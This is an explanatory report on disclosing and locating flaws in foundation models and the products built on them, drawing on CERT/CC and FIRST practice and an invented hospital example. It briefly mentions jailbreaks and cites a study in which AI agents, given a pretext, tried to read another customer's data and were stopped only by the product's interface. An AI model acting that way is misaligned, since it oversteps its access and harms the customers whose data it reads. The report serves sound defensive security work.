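# Whom to notify when a flaw in a foundation model harms products built on it

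## Who stands between a foundation model and the people who use it?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products run. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Few organisations can afford to train one, so most companies that sell AI products build on someone else's model, and many access it through a third company's servers. A fault in the model can therefore appear in products whose makers did not cause it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a flaw in one model could recur unnoticed in dozens of products and services, yet people who report AI flaws often notify only one vendor.

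Whoever finds a flaw in a foundation model has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. For ordinary software, security researchers have a fairly settled practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which they first tell those who can act on the problem, then tell the public on an agreed schedule. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*, and much of the vocabulary of CVD comes from its public guide. That vocabulary developed around software that a vendor ships and a customer installs, whereas products built on foundation models have more parties between the model's developer and the user.

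### The parties, in an invented example

Suppose that a hospital buys a product that summarises patients' notes. A software firm makes the product but has no model of its own. Each time a doctor asks for a summary, the product sends the text to another company's model, which runs on a cloud platform. A researcher discovers that when a referral letter has a certain layout, the summary leaves out the allergy warnings. (The hospital, the firm and the fault are all invented.)

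The table lists the five parties in this chain from upstream (towards the supplier of a component) to downstream (towards the products and people that depend on it). The last column gives only likely losses, because what each party loses depends on its contracts and local law.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change | What it loses if the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
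| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Its training data and its own tests; customers' text only if the platform shares it | The model itself | Reputation, and business across every product on the model |
| Hosting platform | The cloud company | Traffic, as far as customers let it keep any | Which models and versions it serves, and any filters around them | Customers, who may move elsewhere |
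| Integrator | The software firm | Its own code and instructions; letters and summaries if its contract allows | The instructions, the handling of documents, the choice of model | Contracts, and perhaps damages |
| Operator | The hospital | The letters, the summaries and the patient's record | Whether and how staff use the product | Patients' trust, and perhaps damages |
| End user | The doctor and the patient | The doctor sees the summary and can open the letter; the patient usually sees neither | How far the doctor relies on the summary | Professional standing for the doctor, health or life for the patient |

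The model provider is the organisation that trains a foundation model and controls its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) or its official release. It may still know very little about a failure in a product built on the model. For example, when a provider offers its model through Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that hosts models from several companies, AWS copies the provider's software into accounts run by AWS staff. AWS says that providers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. However, AWS requires a setting named provider_data_share for access to certain models, and under that setting Bedrock may keep customers' data and share it with the model provider. The provider in the hospital example might therefore be able to look up the defective summaries, or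 might have no record of them, depending on which model the software firm chose.

It also may not know that the hospital exists. CERT/CC's *Vendor*, which counts AI service providers among software vendors, gives an example of three companies in which the first writes the fix, the second builds on the first's component, and the third builds on the second's product. The first company may not know about the third.

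The hosting platform, the company that serves models to customers, is better placed to see the traffic, though customers can limit what it records, too. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets customers decide whether Bedrock keeps their prompts and outputs. When retention is set to "none", AWS writes no request or response to durable storage. A firm that handles medical letters has good reason to choose that setting to protect patients' privacy, but the platform would then have no record of the missing warnings.

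A platform can deploy fixes quickly. Cloud companies run few distinct copies of their software and control them centrally, so, as CERT/CC's *Other Roles and Variations* points out, they can repair every system within minutes of changing the code. CERT/CC is describing ordinary code, though. A platform waiting for the model provider to correct a model has no fix to deploy, but it can stop serving the faulty version or go back to an older one.

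The next group is the application deployers, the organisations that build or run a product on someone else's model. The integrator writes the product and the operator runs it, though a single company can do both. The software firm has the most options of anyone downstream of the model. It could convert every letter to plain text before the model reads it, compare each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record, or switch to a different model. It cannot change how the hosted model reads the layout. The hospital's options are cruder. It can switch the summaries off or tell its doctors to read the original letters.

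If the model were open-weight, anyone could download, copy and modify its weights. The software firm could then run and alter its own copy, but the model provider could not update every copy in circulation.

End users are the people who use the product or are affected by its output, so they include both the doctor and the patient. *Recital 13* of the EU's AI Act notes that an AI system may affect people other than the organisation using it. The patient may never learn that a model was used for the summary, and even an alert doctor may not know which model it was. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a common form for reporting AI flaws, after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Developers told them that one model reaches the public by many routes. People use Anthropic's Claude on a website, through an API (an interface that lets other software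 call the model) or inside products such as the code editor Cursor. To repair a fault, a developer needs to know the model, the version, the route and the user's location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

### What counts as a flaw, and what counts as a fix

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability in almost the same words but limits it to security policy. A flaw does not require an attacker. In the case of the referral letters, an ordinary clinic with an unusual template is enough to trigger one.

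"Vulnerability" is harder to define. The glossary of *FLARE-AI* defines it the same way as "hazard", as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that security professionals use the first word and safety engineers the second. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed has a more useful test, a yes-or-no question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Following that test, "vulnerability" here has the narrower meaning of a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The allergy problem may be a vulnerability, since anyone who can send the hospital a referral letter could choose the bad layout on purpose, though few people seem likely to. It is a flaw either way. Once it has caused harm, there has also been an incident, which Longpre and colleagues define as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

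A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Jailbreaks shape much of the public's idea of what a model flaw is, but the allergy case doesn't involve one. The doctor makes a legitimate request that triggers no safeguard, and the model gives a wrong answer.

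CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* follows the US Department of Defense's definitions, in which remediation removes a vulnerability and mitigation lessens its impact without removing it. Here "fix" means remediation, and both "fix" and "mitigation" apply to flaws of any kind. The model provider would fix the flaw by retraining the model to read the layout correctly. If the software firm reformats the letters, it only mitigates the model's flaw, even if its own summaries never drop an allergy again, because every other product on the same model still has the problem. The simplest mitigation CERT/CC mentions is advice to disable the affected feature, which the hospital can do with its off switch. CERT/CC regards mitigation as a stopgap and prefers a full fix in nearly all cases. In the hospital example, only the model provider can supply a full fix, and it is the party furthest from the patient.

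### Who else needs to know

CERT/CC treats disclosure as a process that can run for weeks or months, with a published advisory as one event among several. It names five roles. The finder identifies the vulnerability and the reporter notifies the vendor, and they are often the same person. The vendor made or maintains the product. The deployer has to install the patch or take some other action. The coordinator helps the others work together. All of them keep asking what they should do in response to what they know, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when they have nothing more to do and no one else to inform.

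Because the second question asks what each party needs to know, a reporter can give different parties different amounts of detail. The hospital needs to know that summaries may omit allergies, but it has little use for the test letters the model provider would use to reproduce the fault. The "when" matters because, according to CERT/CC, a public warning that offers no course of action can give an adversary the advantage until a remedy exists.

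Cases grow because each new recipient has to ask the same questions again. CERT/CC gives the example of a vendor that investigates a report about its own product, finds that the bug is in a library the product depends on, and has to contact the library's maker. The case is then a multi-party disclosure, in which more than one organisation must act or be told. The software firm would follow the same steps if it traced the missing allergies to the model. If the researcher then found the same fault in other providers' models, it would be a transferable flaw, and the case would expand to include those providers too.

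While the parties work, they may agree to an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw keep it from the public. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes this as an informal agreement that anyone may decline or leave, unlike a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with legal penalties. CERT/CC wants each embargo to have a definite end date, normally a few days to a few months away, and to include only the people and organisations needed to deal with the problem, because embargoes fail more often when they involve more people or last longer. Keeping the group small is difficult when a model has thousands of application deployers.

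A coordinator is a third party that notifies the affected organisations and manages the schedule. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* calls it a relay or information broker and lists several kinds, including national incident response teams, commercial disclosure platforms and large vendors' own product security teams. CERT/CC takes on cases that span many vendors. It also accepts reports about AI, which reporters can choose to send to its case-handling system through the FLARE-AI form. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists there review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and integrators concerned. They can also give the vulnerability a CVE ID, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem.

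### Two meanings of "deployer"

The word "deployer" causes confusion. CERT/CC uses it for anyone responsible for running systems that depend on a vulnerable product, including cloud infrastructure providers, IT departments and individual users. Their usual task is to install a patch. CERT/CC's *Terms and Definitions* equates the deployer with the "user" in ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, two international standards on handling vulnerabilities.

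The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a different test. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition as it stood in May 2026, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The definition does not depend on installing anything. Yesiltuna (2026) found the term earlier in EU law only in a non-binding recital of the Payment Services Directive, and an earlier draft of the AI Act had "user" instead. Both vocabularies use "deployer" where other texts use "user", but they apply it to different organisations.

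Under the EU definition, the hospital is the deployer. The software firm is a "provider" because it puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and more specifically a "downstream provider" because that system integrates a model. Under CERT/CC's definitions, the roles depend on the fix. CERT/CC notes that the vendor of hosted software usually both writes the fix and deploys it. In the example, however, the model provider corrects the model and the cloud platform puts the corrected version into service. The hospital installs nothing unless part of the summarising product runs on its own machines. CERT/CC would most often class a systems integrator such as the software firm as a deployer, and sometimes as a vendor, depending on its contracts. An advisory addressed to "all deployers" could therefore miss the hospital or the software firm, depending on which definition the sender used.

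In this report, "application deployer" means an organisation that builds or runs a product on someone else's model, so it covers both a software firm that builds the product and a hospital that runs it. "Operator" means only the organisation that runs the product. The AI Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, importers and distributors as well. Where "deployer" appears on its own, it has the meaning used by CERT/CC or the AI Act, whichever is named beside it.

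### Why the vendor is not enough

Disclosure practice is based on the idea that a product's vendor is best able to repair it. That idea did not help CERT/CC when it published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. All such classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that the model mislabels them. CERT/CC could not say whom to notify, because the people who devised the algorithm had deployed nothing and there was no easy way to tell which products contained a model trained with it. It concluded that the traditional approach to disclosure may not suit at least some problems in AI.

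A foundation model is an easier case in one respect, because it has an owner who can be identified and contacted. But that owner, the model provider, did not sell the product. It can retrain the model but may have no record of the summaries. The software firm that sold the product is most likely to be liable for it (the law varies), but it cannot alter the model. The patient with the allergy is the one who gets hurt, yet has no contract with either company and no reason to mention penicillin again unless someone warns them.

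## What does CERT/CC advise when one vulnerability affects many vendors?

The simplest disclosure involves two parties, a researcher who finds a vulnerability and a vendor who can repair it. Cases become harder when a product contains parts from other companies, or when several companies have made the same mistake. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) draws on nearly three decades of such cases, and CERT/CC now revises it as a website. Householder and colleagues describe what has and hasn't worked in their experience rather than set a standard, and they think many of the disputed questions have no single right answer.

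According to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, the main difficulty is getting organisations with different motives and different amounts of time to coordinate their development, testing and release. CERT/CC says a coordinator is almost guaranteed either to miss some downstream vendor or to have one vendor ready to publish while the others catch up.

### When products share a faulty component

In what CERT/CC calls a vertical supply chain, many products have the same vulnerability because they all depend on the same component. The component is often a library, a package of code that programmers build into their own products. A typical case has six steps:

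1. A researcher finds a vulnerability in a product and reports it to the product's vendor.
2. The vendor traces the fault to a library and reports it to the library's vendor.
3. The library vendor writes a fix.
4. The library vendor sends out the fix through its usual distribution channel, which reaches the first product's vendor and all the other vendors that use the library.
5. Each of those vendors builds the fix into its own product.
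6. The library vendor and the product vendors all notify the public.

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a vendor two options for the second step when it receives a report about someone else's library. It can redirect the researcher to the library's vendor, or it can contact that vendor itself and act as coordinator. A researcher who already knows that the library is at fault can report directly to the library's vendor.

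Only one company has to develop the fix, but every other affected vendor has to integrate it, test it and get its customers to install it. CERT/CC says large groups of users often stay vulnerable while they wait for their own product's vendor to release the fix. It has coordinated such cases for Microsoft's SQL database software and for Oracle's Outside In, a library that other products use to read documents.

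Fixes for Android phones used to pass through an especially long chain. The library's developer fixed the code, Google added the fix to Android, the phone's manufacturer updated its customised version of Android, and the mobile network customised and tested the result before it reached the phone. According to CERT/CC, each additional step makes a fix less likely to arrive in time, or at all. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of happening promptly, independently of the others, the chance that all four did would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

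### When several vendors make the same mistake

In a horizontal supply chain, several products have the same vulnerability but no common component to repair. The researcher reports the vulnerability to each vendor, and each vendor fixes its own product and notifies its own deployers. Deployers that use several of the products may have to install several patches. If a vendor also supplies other companies, its fix must then be passed down a vertical supply chain. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases more complex than vertical ones, but fortunately rare.

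Companies can separately make the same mistake in several ways. A protocol, the set of rules by which machines communicate, may leave something unspecified. Programmers may copy a vulnerable example from a book or website. Some tutorials leave out security features or switch them off to keep the lesson simple, and readers then do the same in real products.

When a problem originates in a protocol's specification, or in the reference version that vendors test against, usually every product that supports the feature needs a fix. CERT/CC's example of a protocol case is the 2002 disclosure of vulnerabilities in SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, which administrators use to monitor and control network equipment. PROTOS, a test suite from a research group at the University of Oulu in Finland, exposed the vulnerabilities. Householder and colleagues called the disclosure the most complex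 CERT/CC had coordinated. On its current website, CERT/CC says only that it remains among the most complex.

The Android certificate case involved many more vendors. Many Android apps did not properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity, so an attacker between the phone and the server could impersonate the server and read the traffic. CERT/CC identified more than 23,000 distinct vulnerable apps and coordinated with thousands of vendors. When it spot-checked some of the apps, it found that developers had independently made the same errors, which it treats as only one contributing factor. No upstream company could correct the errors that developers had made in their own code.

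### From first report to publication

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says reporters should make a good-faith effort to work directly with the affected vendor before publishing anything, whether or not CERT/CC takes the case. When CERT/CC receives a report, it forwards the report to the affected vendors as soon as practical and includes the reporter's name unless the reporter objects.

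CERT/CC then aims to publish after 45 days, even if no vendor has a patch. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on a security mailing list in October of that year. The 45 days run from the initial report according to its policy, but from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact vendors according to its advice to them. These dates will usually be close, but they could be further apart in a large case where CERT/CC keeps discovering new vendors.

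Large organisations already find CERT/CC's 45-day deadline difficult, and CERT/CC doubts that a shorter one would help. It also expects that if it kept vulnerabilities quiet until a fix existed, frustrated researchers would publish on their own to force vendors to act. It publishes earlier if there is evidence that attackers are using the vulnerability, and later if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. The second exception matters for protocol flaws like the ones in SNMP. Householder and colleagues put the normal range across the industry at 45 to 90 days and advise both sides to treat a stated period as the start of a negotiation.

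CERT/CC knows of no requirement that someone who finds a vulnerability must report it to the vendor. The finder can do nothing or publish immediately, though vendors may be less cooperative next time. A reporter who has chosen to coordinate is free to publish if the vendor can't be reached, or if the vendor reviews the report and declines to act. CERT/CC says that a vendor's decision not to act ends the reporter's implied obligation to it.

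CERT/CC considers a vendor non-responsive if the reporter has tried repeatedly to get in touch, the vendor has been silent for at least two weeks, and the agreed embargo date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, at least six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last response. The reporter may then publish, but CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand to give it a last chance to prepare. Once there is evidence of attacks, the embargo is effectively over, and everyone involved should be ready to publish whatever advice they have.

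A reporter can ask a coordinator for help at any point. Some do so because there are too many vendors to contact, because a vendor doesn't answer or disputes the report, or because they don't have time to see the case through. If a vendor has a history of threatening researchers, a coordinator can pass on the report without revealing who sent it.

### How CERT/CC chooses its cases

CERT/CC does not accept every case. It considers the scope and severity of the vulnerability and whether its involvement would add anything. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that CERT/CC may also turn down valid reports because it lacks time or resources.

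To make these choices consistent, CERT/CC uses SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a set of decision trees for people with different responsibilities for a vulnerability. A coordinator's tree has seven questions. One asks whether the report is already public, and another whether anyone has contacted the supplier, which is SSVC's word for the vendor. If nobody has, CERT/CC's *Coordination Triage Decisions* explains, CERT/CC may encourage the reporter to do so and to submit a new request if the supplier doesn't respond. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* describes how the other five answers affect its decision:

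| Question | How the answer affects CERT/CC's decision |
|---|---|
| Is the report credible? | If not, CERT/CC declines |
| Does the vulnerability affect one supplier or many? | Many suppliers make CERT/CC more likely to help, because such cases become complicated quickly |
| Are the suppliers already engaged? | If so, CERT/CC is less likely to coordinate, because it has less to do |
| How useful is the vulnerability to an attacker? | High utility makes CERT/CC more likely to coordinate |
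| Could it affect public safety? | A significant impact makes CERT/CC more likely to coordinate |

Based on these questions, CERT/CC has little reason to take on a flaw in one product whose vendor is already working with the researcher, but much more reason to accept a credible report about a flaw in fifty products when most of their vendors haven't replied. CERT/CC says the tree works for its own purposes and other coordinators should adapt it, so a national response team might decide differently on the same report.

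CERT/CC decides separately whether to publish its own advisory. It considers whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, whether the supplier is involved, and how much the advisory would add to what the public already knows. CERT/CC sees less need to publish if the supplier seems likely to do so anyway.

### Why more parties make an embargo harder to keep

If n organisations all need to talk to each other directly, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between them, because each organisation has n − 1 others to talk to and each link is shared by two organisations. Five organisations have 10 links, 50 have 1,225, and 1,000 have 499,500. CERT/CC dealt with more than 1,000 vendors in the Android case.

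To avoid this, CERT/CC has traditionally held a separate conversation with each organisation, which Householder and colleagues call hub-and-spoke. Fifty organisations then need only 50 conversations. The coordinator can also control who knows what, since each conversation has just two participants. But somebody has to keep careful track of all those conversations, and the coordinator can become a bottleneck when a case is busy. For some of its larger cases, CERT/CC has instead used conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists. These put the parties in direct contact, but sometimes make it harder for them to agree.

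Neither arrangement reduces the number of people who know about the vulnerability, and any of those people might leak it. Even a small leak can do damage, because a skilled person who knows only that some feature has a flaw can often find it. For this reason, Householder and colleagues advise against hinting publicly at a vulnerability before releasing the details ("Don't tease").

The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that someone else will discover the vulnerability independently. Householder and colleagues cite widely varying estimates of how often this happens. Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile of vulnerabilities and estimated that other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. Herr and Schneier put the yearly rate between 11% and 20% for browsers in 2013 to 2015, and at 22% for Android in 2015 to 2016. If discoveries were spread evenly over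 the year, even the 22% rate would mean only about a 3% chance of rediscovery during a 45-day embargo. On those figures, rediscovery seems a modest danger for a short embargo but a serious one if the embargo lasts most of a year. The data are about a decade old, and the rates may have risen since.

CERT/CC recommends considering a shorter embargo when a case involves many parties. But CERT/CC's *How to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* also notes that such cases tend to take longer to resolve. The cases that most need a long embargo are therefore the least likely to keep it, and CERT/CC has no formula for choosing the length.

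Vendors also work at different speeds. If vendor A finishes its fix before vendor B, A can reasonably object to leaving its customers vulnerable while B catches up, but B's customers can reasonably object to the extra danger they would face if A published first. Householder and colleagues see no single right answer, but they have found that it helps to remind vendors that they will probably share future cases. A vendor that repeatedly publishes early will probably be left out of later cases, and a vendor that is fast this time may be slow the next. Coordinators sometimes don't notify a vendor at all if they don't trust it to cooperate. This protects the embargo, but the vendor's customers have to wait longer for a fix.

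### Downstream vendors, service providers and deployers

Householder and colleagues usually first notify whoever must write the patch, because nobody downstream can install it until it's written. They can notify downstream vendors and deployers later. When CERT/CC coordinates a case, it shares its draft advisory with the vendor, the reporter and downstream vendors before anyone publishes.

CERT/CC's advice depends heavily on whether the originating vendor knows who its downstream vendors are. If it knows most of them, CERT/CC suggests that it might extend the embargo to give them time to build the fix into their products before publication. If many of them are unknown and have a large or important group of users, CERT/CC favours a shorter embargo and more publicity, because those vendors will learn of the problem through publication. The news may surprise them, but the originating vendor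 will at least have a contact for the next case.

Householder and colleagues discuss organisations beyond the usual product vendors in a short section of the 2017 guide, "Coordinating Further Downstream". They say that vendors and coordinators sometimes bring in infrastructure and service providers early in high-impact cases, if those providers can put mitigations in place before a fix exists. This is especially helpful when the vulnerability might affect the infrastructure needed to deliver the patch. For instance, if a flaw could disable the networks that carry software updates, the people who run those networks need some protection first.

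Householder and colleagues don't answer yes or no in the next section, "Do You Include Deployers?", which is only two sentences long. They first raise fairness, asking what criteria would justify notifying one service provider and not another. They then say that as more people are told different things, a leak eventually becomes certain and "you might as well go public." They don't say how many deployers that would take. On its current website, CERT/CC raises the same fairness problem for vendors and says the goal should be to give all affected vendors as much information as possible, as soon as possible.

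CERT/CC does tell some deployers about a vulnerability before publication. It generally shares information early with anyone who can contribute to the solution and with whom it has a trusted relationship. This includes vendors (often even those whose products are not vulnerable), outside experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. A power station may therefore get a warning that a small business using the same software does not. There is a good safety argument for that choice, but the case for telling sponsors early seems weaker unless they can also help.

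### What FIRST adds

CERT/CC strongly recommends *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of teams that handle security incidents and vulnerabilities. FIRST worked with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on the guidelines, which divide vendors into upstream, downstream and peer vendors and give advice for each.

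FIRST advises an upstream vendor to find out who depends on its products and to set up trusted ways of contacting them before an emergency. When a vulnerability appears, the vendor should tell downstream vendors when it plans to publish and allow enough time for the fix to reach them. FIRST also advises the vendor to consider passing on information about every fix, however minor the vulnerability seems.

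A downstream vendor should keep an inventory of the components it uses and install each new version that the upstream vendor recommends, rather than only the security patches. FIRST gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, whose developers fixed a bug in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. Vendors that had moved to the new version had the fix eleven months before those that waited for a labelled security patch.

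Peer vendors are on the same level of the supply chain. FIRST's definition covers companies that have built the same technology independently, as in CERT/CC's horizontal pattern, and companies that build on the same upstream technology, such as Red Hat and SUSE. FIRST advises vendors to know who their peers are, cooperate to protect shared customers, and bring in a coordinator where necessary. A vendor may not cooperate because it doesn't know that a rival uses the same component, or because it hopes to gain a competitive advantage by keeping quiet. A vendor that acts alone can also harm its peers by accident, because its published fix may reveal the same vulnerability in their products.

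FIRST gives two examples of peers failing to communicate. The first is httpoxy, a vulnerability in a common method by which web servers run other programs. Someone discovered it in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how it affected other implementations. In 2016 an exploit turned up in real use, and the wider investigation that followed produced 14 CVE IDs. The second is a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. One DNS program had a defence in 1999, and people stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many other DNS programs lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. Every vendor had access to the information for those nine years, so publication alone was not enough to make them act.

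Researchers often unintentionally cause a communication gap by reporting a vulnerability to one vendor when it affects several. FIRST recognises that researchers cannot see everyone who uses a component. It relies largely on the vendor that receives the report to pass it to the component's publisher or a coordinator. Researchers can also report directly to a coordinator. If all the vendors use the same CVE ID for the same unmodified code, their customers can tell whether they are still exposed.

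FIRST partly disagrees with CERT/CC about advance warnings. It suggests that when many vendors are affected and secrecy is difficult, a vendor or researcher should consider publishing a limited notice before the fix is ready for release. The notice can name the product, the worst possible impact and the place where the advisory will appear, but should not hint at how to exploit the flaw. OpenSSL's developers did something similar on 28 April 2016, when they announced that fixes for several serious vulnerabilities would come out on 3 May. This gave everyone who depended on OpenSSL five days to find their affected systems and arrange for staff to update them. Householder and colleagues would worry that attackers could use those five days to look for the vulnerabilities. The OpenSSL notice seems easier to defend than a vague hint, because a fix was due on a firm date only days away. A notice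 with no fix expected soon would give attackers the same clue for much longer.

### Who heard late about Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, were vulnerabilities in the design of computer processors. Chip makers could update some of the low-level code that controls a processor, but they couldn't redesign chips already in people's computers. Much of the protection had to come from the makers of operating systems and browsers, who changed their own software to work around the flaw. This differed from CERT/CC's vertical pattern, in which the originating vendor supplies a fix and everyone else integrates it. Because the downstream vendors had to develop their own mitigations, they needed to understand the problem long before publication.

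CERT/CC says that when vendors don't give coordinators enough notice, as with Meltdown and Spectre, coordinators may have to rush out advisories while they are still trying to understand the issue. People who rely on those advisories can then get wrong or inadequate advice. According to the headline of an article by Simon Sharwood in *The Register*, which CERT/CC cites, Intel's reason for not telling response teams and governments was that they couldn't help fix the flaws.

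Intel's reasoning is based only on who could help repair the flaw, so it only superficially resembles the advice to keep an embargo small and tell people only what they need to know. Coordinators could not repair a processor, but they did have to tell thousands of organisations which updates to install and what the updates would leave unprotected. That guidance matters most when there is no complete fix. As a coordinator, CERT/CC has an interest in hearing early, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. With enough notice, coordinators can prepare accurate instructions and publish them when the vendors release their patches.

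## How can a researcher tell which layer the flaw is in?

Householder and colleagues usually give the first notice to whoever must write the patch. When a product built on a foundation model fails, the researcher often can't tell who that is. Only the model provider can fix a fault in the model, but the integrator has to fix a fault in its product's code, and the provider can do little with a report about it. Outsiders can rarely inspect the model or the product's code, but they can change one layer at a time and see whether the failure continues.

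### Six tests

The tests start with the product and then replace or alter its parts. In the last row, "tools" are functions the model can use through the product, such as searching a patient's record. "Permissions" determine what those tools may read or change.

| Test | If the failure continues | If the failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same input in the product | The failure is repeatable, and the integrator can start work on it | The failure may be rare, or someone may have changed the product or the model |
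| Send the same input to the model through the provider's official interface | The model is probably at fault, and its provider can fix it | The cause is probably in the product or its host, so the integrator or the hosting platform can act |
| Use the same model through another host | The first host is probably not the cause | The first host's version, settings or filters may be the cause, and the host can change them |
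| Try another product on the same model | The model is the likely cause, unless the products share other software | The second product avoids or catches the failure, so the first integrator can probably do the same |
| Try other providers' models | The flaw may be transferable, and several providers may have to act | The fault is probably specific to the first model, and the integrator could switch |
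| Change the product's instructions, tools and permissions, one at a time | Those settings are probably not the cause | The integrator can at least mitigate the failure, even if the model causes it |

Researchers don't have to finish all six before telling anyone. If a repeatable failure could hurt people, the integrator can start mitigating it while the researcher looks for the cause.

The comparison with the bare model works only if the model receives the same input both times. A product may convert a scanned letter to text, shorten it or add instructions before the model reads it. If the conversion deletes the allergy line and the researcher pastes the converted text into the model, the summary will still lack the allergy, and the researcher will wrongly blame the model. Checking first that the model's input contains the fact missing from the summary can prevent this mistake.

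Several vendors run a safety filter in front of the model, so even the official interface doesn't show the model's behavior alone. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in businesses, these filters stopped some runs before the model had answered. A researcher can tell when this happens because Anthropic's interface returns a coded refusal with no text, OpenAI's returns an error, and Google's returns a fixed message. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compared how often models refuse biology questions, likewise attributes Anthropic's high refusal rate to the access path rather than the model's weights.

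A provider may also pass a request to a different model. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, found that a fallback model had answered at least one request in 27.6% of 801 trials. A researcher should therefore record both the model requested and the model that replied for each request.

Hosting platforms can alter a model too, for instance by compressing it to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that services offering the same model varied in speed, error handling and the length of text they accepted. If a host cut off the end of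 a long referral letter that listed allergies last, only that host's customers would lose the allergy information.

For an open-weight model, the researcher can also run a private copy, though this can introduce new faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) found that when people ran open-source models themselves and got incorrect behaviour, the most likely causes were the computing environment and its configuration. Defects in how the software split up and processed text accounted for another 17.2% of the 239 cases.

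Comparing products is harder, because the researcher needs to know that the products use the same model. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* ran the same simulated medical visits through five products that draft clinical notes and found that one made significantly more errors than the other four. Its integrator may have chosen a worse model or written worse software around a good one, and the comparison can't show which.

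A product that behaves correctly may still contain a faulty model. In *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), AI agents in 56 trials were given a pretext for reading another customer's data, and the product's interface blocked the request every time, whatever the model had decided. Without that barrier, the agents' behaviour varied between providers and even between releases from one provider. Testing only the protected product would not have shown whether the model was safe.

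### How many times to run each test

*LIDL* (2026), a system for finding faults in software built on language models, notes that some standard debugging methods need a test that fails the same way every time. A language model may not fail the same way twice, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, but setting it to zero doesn't make the answers identical. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly at temperature zero, because the mix of requests that a server processes together can slightly change its arithmetic. Most of the differences were harmless, but the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

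*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same outcome (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Some of that variation came from the AI system that classified the answers.

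Too few trials can lead a researcher to blame the wrong company. Suppose the model leaves out the allergy in one run out of five, and the researcher tries the bare model five times. There is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five summaries will include the allergy, which would lead the researcher to clear the model and wrongly suspect the software firm. With 20 runs, that chance falls to about 1%.

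More generally, if each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Failure rate per run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 5.5% | 16% | 43% | 97% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |

The 5.5% rate comes from *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), which ran safety prompts 100 times each. It is the average failure rate over the prompts at temperature zero, and it rose to 7.6% at a temperature of 1.0. Broadwater warns that three or fewer runs can miss such failures. Larsen recommends as few as one to three runs at low temperatures for finding a model's usual response to a request, but catching an occasional failure takes many more.

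If 60 runs produce no failures, the researcher can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. That may not reassure a hospital that summarises thousands of letters.

An integrator can learn more from each failed run because it has its own logs. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that traces a failure through the recorded steps to specific layers of the software around the model. The method then groups failures with the same cause, since a single failed run may be an accident. Outside researchers seldom have those records, so they have to rely on repeating their tests.

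### Where terms of service limit the tests

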